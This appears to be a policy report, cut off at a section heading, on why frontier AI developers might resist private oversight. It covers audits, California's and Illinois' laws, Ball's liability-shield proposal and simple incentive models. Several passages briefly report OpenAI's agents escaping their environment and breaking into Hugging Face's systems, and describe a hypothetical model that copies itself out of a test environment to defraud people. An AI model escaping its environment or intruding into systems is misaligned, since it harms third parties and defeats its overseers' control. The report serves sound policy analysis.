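# Why AI developers might resist private oversight when they expect to deploy transformative AI

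## What private oversight is and why a developer would accept it

Private oversight of artificial intelligence means that a body outside government checks AI developers. It can do this by setting standards, carrying out audits or issuing certificates, with or without backing in law. The idea appeals to people who want outside scrutiny of frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models) but doubt that a government agency could hire the right experts or keep up with the technology. California enacted a version in September 2026, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

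Many versions of private oversight work only if developers find it worthwhile to take part. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* (2025), Anton Leicht asked why a developer that thinks it is about to change the world would not opt out entirely. He was describing what this report calls transformative deployment, the release or internal use of a system that its developer expects to fundamentally change the economy or the balance of power. Leicht granted that such cases are a small share of plausible futures, but he suspected that they include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong.

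### The forms, from weakest to strongest

A rough way to rank the forms is by how hard it is for a developer to walk away.

A company's own safety policy is at the weak end of private oversight. It is self-regulation, since the company both writes and enforces the rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first well-known policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon, and promises to hold back a model that is too risky until safeguards are in place. Other developers followed with similar documents.

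A company can also invite outsiders in. In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the leading companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR saw things that the public could not, but only because the companies allowed it. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. The signatories promised to work with external auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

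Under opt-in certification, the state vets the private checkers, and developers choose whether to use them. Ball (2025) made the main proposal of this kind in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that meet a standard and are certified by a licensed private body would receive a safe harbor, meaning legal protection from certain claims. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is a milder example. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), but developers don't have to hire one. A developer that does can cite the audit if it is sued over harm from a model, though the exact legal effect is unclear, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

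Dean Ball made his proposal for private oversight as an outsider, more than a year before he joined OpenAI. He announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would start there on July 6, 2026. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

In stronger forms of private oversight, the law makes the check compulsory and the government licenses the checkers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026, would do both. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the model, the bill would require frontier developers to submit to review by competing verification organizations, and the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved inadequate. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,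 reported in mid-September that the bill was still waiting for a hearing. Illinois already has a compulsory check, but without the licensing. Its SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

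The most binding form of private oversight is an industry body supervised by the government. AI has none yet, but finance does. Every US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules, inspects its members and can permanently bar a firm from the business, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants Congress to build an AI equivalent out of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association. Developers would have to belong to it to stay in business, but each member company would have a seat on the board, so compulsory membership would not guarantee strict rules.

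Even a compulsory audit might be fairly shallow for now. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. According to the paper, the best current practice is at level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible.

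### What a developer gains and what it pays

Ball's scheme relies on legal protection to attract developers. Courts have not settled how much care an AI developer owes to people its models harm, and a company might pay a good deal to reduce that uncertainty. Even without a formal safe harbor, an audit report is evidence that the company took care.

The second reason is reputation. A hospital or bank cannot easily tell a careful developer from one that only sounds careful and spends less on safety. An audit helps it tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass audits to do better in procurement, above all with governments and regulated industries. They also expect audits to give insurers and investors data they now lack. These are more predictions than findings, and some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies.

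A developer may also accept a private check to try to avoid a stricter public one. Stricter regulation is a real possibility. Thomas cites a figure showing that 80 percent of US adults want government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered a study of tougher measures, including placing verifiers permanently inside frontier companies. It is harder to show that any given company accepted private oversight for this reason. OpenAI said its November 2026 program of outside assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but that is not the same as saying it wanted to avoid a law.

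The last ordinary reason to accept oversight is that a disaster would hurt the company too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its model development, and California later sued it. Hiring an outsider who caught the fault beforehand would have been worth almost any fee. There is some evidence that outsiders do catch faults. Brundage and colleagues point to problems that the British and American government testing institutes found and developers fixed before release. Those testers were public bodies, however, and a private auditor might not have the same standing.

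A developer has to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks, of which fees are probably the smallest. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, but the computing for a single frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

Delay is more serious, because a company that releases later can lose customers and then the investors who pay for its next model. There is little direct evidence of how long outside checks take. In one secondhand account, someone from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, writing on the page of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, recalled a conversation in which an employee of an AI company said that external evaluators were "very slow" and worse than the company's own staff at drawing out what a model can do.

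Oversight can also expose trade secrets, because the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risks is often the same information a rival would want. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic eventually gave six METR employees office space and broad access to its systems, though not to the architecture of its models. It gave up any veto over their findings but kept the right to redact narrowly defined passages.

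The remaining drawback is that the developer loses some control over release, and how much it loses depends heavily on the form of oversight. Nothing in SB 813 stops a developer from launching a model. Under Thomas's proposal, a developer whose model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests before deployment, and the oversight body could suspend the model if the developer deployed it without them. A company that thinks its next system will change the world would probably mind this loss of control more than the other drawbacks.

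Developers bear most of the costs of private oversight before release. Protection in court and the trust of customers come only after the conduct they are meant to influence, and they are worth something only if courts and customers still matter to the company by then. But a company has reason to want to avoid a disaster in almost any future.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A player's *payoff* is their gains minus their losses, written as one number. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

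Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to accept strict oversight. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A refuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B accepts oversight, A gets 5 by refusing and 3 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and 0 by accepting. A therefore does better by refusing in either case, and so does B. Each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had accepted. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and mutual refusal is its only equilibrium. Thomas sees competition between AI companies in much this way, which is why he wants membership to be compulsory.

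*Repeated play* can change the result. Suppose A and B face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round, and each will accept oversight until the other refuses, then refuse forever. A developer that refuses first gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on *discounting*, which means valuing things less the later they come. If the developer values each round at 90 percent of the one before, the future losses add up to 18, far more than the gain of 2. At 40 percent, they add up to about 1.3, so the developer does better by refusing.

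A company might put so little weight on later rounds because it is impatient, or because it expects no later rounds of the ordinary kind. The calculation is the same either way, and the second case is a simple version of Leicht's worry. But the conclusion depends on the payoffs in the table, and people who disagree about AI oversight often disagree about those. For instance, if one unchecked system could ruin every company, then 5 is far too high a payoff for refusing alone.

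### Open refusal and quieter resistance

A developer can opt out publicly by declining to join an oversight scheme or campaigning against a law that would require one. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires such audits.

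A developer can also stay in an oversight scheme and make sure its requirements are light. This may well be the more attractive option, because the company keeps much of the reputation for openness while avoiding some of the burden.

A developer can choose a lenient auditor. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, and the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The standard warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly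 and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties are not evidence that Accenture will be lenient, but an outsider would have trouble telling if it were.

A developer can also limit oversight by narrowing what assessors can see. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The terms that came out in November were more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved contacted Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, a critic of the program, said that none of the assessors could read the staff's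 internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons; the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral party. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some limits are reasonable, and Anthropic has them too, but the gap between OpenAI's promise and its terms is harder to justify.

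Finally, a company can rewrite a commitment when it comes due. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into numbered safety levels and promised to define level four by the time it reached level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections. By then its policy gave only broad capability thresholds for level four, without the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main version history on its website did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

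## What developers expect, and what a month of delay costs them

Leicht's worry depends on developers expecting to transform the economy soon. If they expect to do so only decades from now, or not at all, courts and customers matter to them about as much as to any other company. Executives often talk as if a transformation were close. But a company raising money has reason to sound ambitious, and its lawyers have reason to list every conceivable risk, so the exact wording and audience of a statement matter when judging what a developer expects.

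### What developers have said

OpenAI once warned investors that they might find it hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The warning appeared in a notice to investors in OpenAI Global, LLC, which ran OpenAI's business before a restructuring in 2025. The notice also warned that they could lose all their capital. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes the warning about money, but its headline goes further than OpenAI, which wrote only that money's role was hard to foresee. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from disappointed investors, so this one shows that OpenAI thought the possibility worth listing but is weak evidence of how likely OpenAI thought it was.

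Anthropic made a firmer claim in 2023, while it was trying to raise $300 million. According to AIwire (2023), relaying a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors in its pitch deck that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would then be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A developer that believed this would have had a strong reason to refuse any delay in those two years. But investors pay more for a lead that lasts, so Anthropic had a motive to make the claim whether or not it believed it. It also wrote of "companies" in the plural, which leaves room for several winners. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close competitors, though it is too early to judge the prediction about later cycles.

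Executives' statements from 2026 are more useful, because they concern the next year or two. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if more computing power keeps producing more capable models for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks extremely rapid economic growth could follow. The forecast depends on that trend continuing, but he cites more than a decade of evidence for it. In the same essay he asks for mandatory testing by outside parties, so developers who expect transformative AI evidently don't always oppose oversight.

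Google's leaders have spoken more narrowly. In October 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI speeds up the development of better AI. Two weeks later chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call that AI was already improving Google's training and release speed, and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. (Both remarks come secondhand from a newsletter post by therandomarchivist, in *2027*.) Statements on an earnings call are better evidence of sincere belief than those in a pitch deck, since executives who mislead shareholders on a call can end up in court. But Pichai was describing how fast Google builds models, not predicting that AI would transform the economy.

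Some staff have made statements that would be odd as marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, Axios reported in September. His colleague Jacob Coxon left the company, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Giving up a job is better evidence of belief than any written statement, but it is evidence only about Coxon, not about the people still at the company who decide whether to accept an audit.

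### What their business decisions suggest

Developers also do many things that companies with ordinary plans do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, in what MIT Technology Review called a blockbuster offering. Buyers of those shares presumably expect profits that will be worth having. It is harder to infer what Anthropic expects, because a company that expected to transform the economy in 2027 would want cash for computing power just as much as a company that didn't.

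Sales to businesses are similarly ambiguous. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Customers who sign long contracts expect the supplier to still exist and be accountable when the contract ends. But Todd notes that revenue pays for more computing power, so a developer could seek these customers mainly to finance the next model.

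Changes to OpenAI's corporate structure may be further evidence of what it expects. When it first took outside investment, OpenAI capped what investors could earn, explaining that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them and its staff. Under the terms Fortune (2024) described, investors also stood to gain nothing from AGI itself. OpenAI then moved to ordinary stock. In a 2025 letter on OpenAI's website, Altman wrote that the old arrangement made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies. That counts against the idea that he expects the first company to build AGI to take everything. But a cap on huge returns bothers only people who think the returns might be huge, so the change is consistent with expecting enormous profits and expecting money to remain useful.

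A more cynical view is that the executives' beliefs hardly matter. Only very large investors and suppliers of computing power can pay for frontier models, and they want a return. A developer that held back a finished product purely out of conscience would lose these backers to a rival, so only companies that behave like profit maximizers stay at the frontier. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

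The cynics may well be right about the pressure, but their argument is good news for private oversight. A normal profit-seeking company will lobby against costly rules, but it will also respond to lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers. Selling shares to the public should make it more responsive, because the threat of a lawsuit can lower its share price and anger its shareholders years before a court rules. Leicht's problem arises only if the people in charge hold unusual beliefs and have enough freedom to act on them.

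### How the belief enters the decision

Suppose a developer can skip an outside check and release its model sooner. In a very simple version of the choice, skipping is worthwhile when

*s* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *F*

Here *V* is the value of arriving first, and *s* is how much skipping the check raises the chance of arriving first. *F* is the penalty the developer expects to face later for skipping the check, and *d* is the ordinary discount for that delay. The remaining term, *p*, is the chance that a transformation comes before the penalty and makes it meaningless.

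Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for skipping a check is $10 billion, the discount factor is 0.9, and skipping raises the developer's chance of arriving first by one percentage point. If arriving first is worth $200 billion and no transformation is coming, skipping gains the developer $2 billion and costs it $9 billion, so it accepts the check. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the penalty will never matter, the expected cost falls to $4.5 billion and it still accepts. It would refuse only if it put that chance above about 78 percent. But if it thinks arriving first is worth $10 trillion, skipping gains it $100 billion, and it refuses even if it is certain to pay the penalty in full.

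In this example, the belief affects the developer's decision mostly through the size of the prize. The fading of later penalties, which is closer to Leicht's worry, matters less unless the developer is very confident. If that is right, making penalties arrive sooner would have limited benefit. But the result depends heavily on *V*, the difference between arriving first and arriving a little later. If several companies arrive at about the same time and all do well, that difference could be modest even in a transformed economy.

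If money counts for less after a transformation, a possibility OpenAI raised in its old notice, then both fines and profits count for less. Developers who expect this have less reason to race for profit, but they still have reason to race for the parts of *V* that money doesn't measure, such as power or the chance to stop a more careless rival from getting there first.

Money could also become more important. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much automated labor it controls afterward. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. If something similar holds for companies, a fine before the breakthrough would hurt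 more than usual, because it would reduce the wealth that determines how much automated labor the developer controls later. A fine after the breakthrough would not have this effect.

### What interest rates can show

The same beliefs should affect how much people save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either way, borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. A standard textbook approximation, with a term added for the risk of extinction, is

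*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is plain impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The multiplier *γ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a lean present and a rich future.

If impatience is 1 percent and the multiplier is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent with growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk. With growth of 10 percent, it rises to 11 percent. Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, which raises the rate to about 12 percent. A penalty due in five years counts for 86 percent as much as one due today at a rate of 3 percent, and 57 percent as much at 12 percent. By this arithmetic, rapid growth reduces the weight of the future far more than a risk of extinction at Hubinger's level does, though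 neither makes a lawsuit penalty five years away irrelevant.

Chow and colleagues originally argued that because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. If so, a formula with a single growth rate may be too crude.

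Even if the test works, for Leicht's purposes it measures the wrong people's expectations. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect utopia or disaster listen to insiders. A developer acts on its own forecast, right or wrong, so insiders' statements are better evidence of how it will treat an auditor, though markets may be better at predicting what will happen.

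### What a month is worth

If developers believe that arriving early matters, how much oversight hurts them depends on how far they fall behind while they wait. The usual measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50 percent. Task length here means the time people need, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

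METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), so over *t* months they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). The table compares this with threefold growth a year, roughly the pace before 2024.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth at the older pace |
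|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |

A month of delay now sets a developer back about as far as two months did at the older pace. The last row also matters for auditors, because Illinois requires an audit once a year, and on this trend the models at the end of that year can handle tasks ten times as long as those at the start. The best public models can handle tasks of about 27 hours, and a year later that would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An auditor who judged a model safe at the start of the year partly because it couldn't carry out a long project alone would have learned little about a model at the end of it.

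The loss from a single month looks smaller, since it leaves a developer about 20 percent behind. METR (2026) wrote in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. A three-month delay is closer to a real gap. Either delay puts a developer behind only if the same check doesn't hold up its rivals equally.

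Time horizon measures capability, not commercial advantage. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economic work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Results also vary greatly by field. In one comparison, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful.

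Data from inside the companies suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies that they succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two hours, far below METR's figure for public models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data and Google's to argue that the popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. His case is good on the level of ability but less persuasive on the trend, since OpenAI's success rate on those tasks had been only 23 percent in March. Todd's revenue figures suggest that being near the frontier doesn't determine who wins customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both near it and one grew far faster than the other.

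### Delayed release and delayed use

How much a developer loses from a month-long audit depends largely on what the audit delays. If it delays only the release of a finished model while the developer trains the next one, the developer loses a month of sales and perhaps no research time. If the developer's own staff must also wait to use the model, the developer loses research time too, and that loss may compound.

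METR published evidence on this on November 5, 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the speedup. The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which are ahead of the public ones.

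OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. That figure is a rough measure of what internal access is worth. It is also an upper limit on the loss from a three-month hold, because losing all coding agents is much worse than waiting for the next version. Even a fraction of that loss would matter to a company short of chips.

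Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead the internal models are. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors speed up their research. Rivals face the same uncertainty, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026), hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

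METR's report also changed some prominent forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had changed little. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down, as they reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

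These dates are uncertain. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup as large as the one they inferred from METR's report, which suggests that the model was missing something. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. In the later post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

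These are outsiders' forecasts, but they are not far from Amodei's "year or two". A developer that expected the breakthrough in September 2027 would see a three-month hold as a third of the time it had left, and a yearly audit would probably happen only once before then. The developer might well tolerate a two-week check, but it would have much more reason to fight a three-month one, especially if the check also kept its own researchers from using the model and its rivals didn't have to wait.

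## How legal liability draws developers in, and when it stops working

A developer that expects a breakthrough within a year or two will want something valuable in return for waiting on an audit. Ball's proposal offers the developer protection from lawsuits.

### Ball's bargain

A tort is a wrongful act that injures people or damages their property, and the victims can sue for money. In the US, tort law is mostly state law, which judges develop case by case. It almost certainly covers AI developers in some form already, though exactly what it requires of them is unsettled.

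Ball wants to give developers a standard they can meet in advance. A legislature would create a commission to license private oversight bodies, after checking that they had the necessary technical and legal skill and were independent of the industry. Each licensed body would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could join one of these bodies or none. A developer that joined would undergo an annual audit, and as long as it met the standards, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that someone else caused by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the rules, and the commission could revoke a negligent body's license.

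Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with older basic technologies. A victim of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody holds a power company responsible for what criminals do with electricity. He thinks AI will be at least as basic, so a developer that had to pay for all misuse would be paying for much of what people do with intelligence. He also expects that victims would sue whichever company has the most money, and that juries without expertise would set the first safety standards. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can do far more to prevent misuse than a phone company can. Ball partly accepts this, since he would protect only developers that meet a higher standard of care.

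By blocking lawsuits over misuse, the shield could also give developers one less reason to avoid auditors. An audit report that lists known faults is useful to anyone who later sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies hide what they learn from a failure to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Ball also considers weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage, or fewer than a set number of deaths. Above that level, developers would have either no protection or a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning a court would assume they took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could instead offer only the presumption, for all tort claims, but Ball concedes that some developers might then choose not to join the private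 oversight system.

*Liability for misuse of models*, a commentary on the proposal, argues that the liability shield needs a ceiling so that developers bear some of the risk themselves. It suggests setting the ceiling at two to three times $23.8 million, the median of US tort verdicts above $10 million, and requiring insurance. This would probably make certified developers more careful, but a shield that stops at around $50 million to $70 million gives a frontier developer little reason to get certified.

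### What the shield leaves out

A developer loses the protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (careless far beyond an ordinary mistake). The protection also doesn't cover claims under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, or ordinary business claims, such as an employee's injury at work.

The most important exclusion for transformative AI is harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that copies itself out of a secure test environment and starts defrauding people online. He thinks OpenAI could and probably should face tort claims for that. About fifteen months after he wrote this, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face. No customer had misused anything, so a certificate under Ball's scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a tort claim.

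The exclusion makes sense, since a developer controls its own systems far better than it controls its customers. But it means the shield doesn't cover a dangerous internal deployment. The developer would still owe damages, which gives it a reason to be careful, but certification wouldn't reduce them. At most, the audit might help it show a court that it had taken care. A developer may also have the most to gain from speed in internal use, if its models are helping to build their successors.

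Ball would rather regulate whole companies than single models, and he includes models that a company uses only internally. A developer that joined to protect its public products might therefore have to open its internal systems to auditors as well. This broad scope is good as long as the developer values that protection, but it gives a developer that cares mainly about an internal system another reason to stay out.

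### Leicht's objection

Leicht worries about public releases too, because a large case can take years, and a developer that doubts courts will matter by then has little reason to value protection in court. He thinks rapid progress and a "sometimes-feverish culture at leading developers" could lead a company to expect that its actions will be judged in a changed world rather than under liability law.

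Liability could stop working in at least two ways. If the system succeeds, the developer may become so rich or so useful that no court would dare to punish it. If the system causes a bad enough disaster, there may be no working court left. A developer that expects either outcome gains little from protection against lawsuits, and it can avoid a delay by staying out of private oversight. Staying out is legal under an opt-in scheme, and Leicht points out that the private bodies would have little basis for confronting a developer before deployment.

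Leicht also objects that the scheme gives lawmakers who want it to work a reason to keep tort law harsh and unpredictable, since developers will join to escape tort law only if they fear it. He thinks politicians might eventually have reformed the law without the scheme. His argument also suggests that the incentive to join is fragile, because a legislature could remove much of it by limiting developers' liability without requiring them to join.

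### The participation condition

A developer gains by joining Ball's scheme if

*C* + *D* < *q* × *L* × *k* + *B*

The left side shows the costs of joining, where *C* is the cost of compliance, such as fees and staff time, and *D* is the cost of delay. On the right, *q* is the chance of a claim that the shield would cover, and *L* is the damages the developer could afford to pay. *k* is the chance that, at the time of judgment, courts can still collect and money still matters. The product of these three is the expected damages that the shield saves the developer. *B* covers all other benefits, such as easier sales to hospitals and banks.

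*Resourced Authority* (2026) uses a similar bargain in a formal model of how communities might govern AI agents. A company that keeps its agent within community-approved limits can lose no more than a bond it has posted. Outside those limits its liability is uncapped, and in the model this difference should make companies want to join. But even uncapped liability deters a company only to the extent that a court could make it pay, which is *L* × *k* again.

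The table compares two releases, using invented numbers. The ordinary product is a somewhat better customer service model, and waiting for the audit costs its developer $200 million in sales. The transformative product is a system that its developer expects to take over much of the world's office work. Arriving first is worth $1 trillion more than arriving later, and waiting for the audit lowers the chance of arriving first by half a percentage point, so the expected cost of the delay is $5 billion. The last column shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for the developer of the transformative product to join.

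| | Ordinary product | Transformative product | Needed for the transformative developer to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost (*C*) | $50 million | $50 million | Not enough even at zero |
| Delay cost (*D*) | $200 million | $5 billion | Below $1.05 billion |
| Chance of a covered claim (*q*) | 10% | 10% | Above 49.5% |
| Damages it could pay (*L*) | $5 billion | $20 billion | Above $99 billion |
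| Chance that courts and money still matter (*k*) | 95% | 50% | Not enough even at 100% |
| Other benefits (*B*) | $100 million | $100 million | Above $4.05 billion |
| **Total cost of joining** | **$250 million** | **$5.05 billion** | |
| **Total benefit of joining** | **$575 million** | **$1.1 billion** | |
| **Decision** | **Joins** | **Refuses** | |

The delay cost makes the biggest difference. If only the ordinary product's delay cost changed, to match the transformative product's, its developer would refuse to join. If instead only the developer's confidence in courts and money fell, from 95 to 50 percent, it would still join, with $350 million in benefits against $250 million in costs. It would refuse only if that confidence fell below 30 percent.

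In this example, Leicht's worry about courts matters less than the cost of delay, but that cost is the least certain number in the table. If the audit delayed every rival equally, the delay might cost the transformative developer only $200 million, and the developer would then join even if it saw just an 8 percent chance that courts and money would still matter. Doubts about whether money will still matter should also shrink the prize, but halving it would still leave the delay costing $2.5 billion, more than twice the total benefit of joining.

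The example also shows that a ceiling on the shield can reduce the number of certified developers, even if it makes those developers more careful. If the shield covered only incidents below $500 million, it would not cover the $5 billion claim against the ordinary product. The developer would be left with $100 million in other benefits and would refuse certification, unless it also expected many smaller claims. For claims arising from an internal deployment, *q* is zero because the shield covers none of them.

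*B* could be larger than the table assumes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when a chatbot gives bad advice, but the provider still gains from making its AI safer, because it can charge more for access. It may still spend too little on safety, since it captures only part of the gain. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is a guide only to ordinary harms.

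### When the harm is larger than the company

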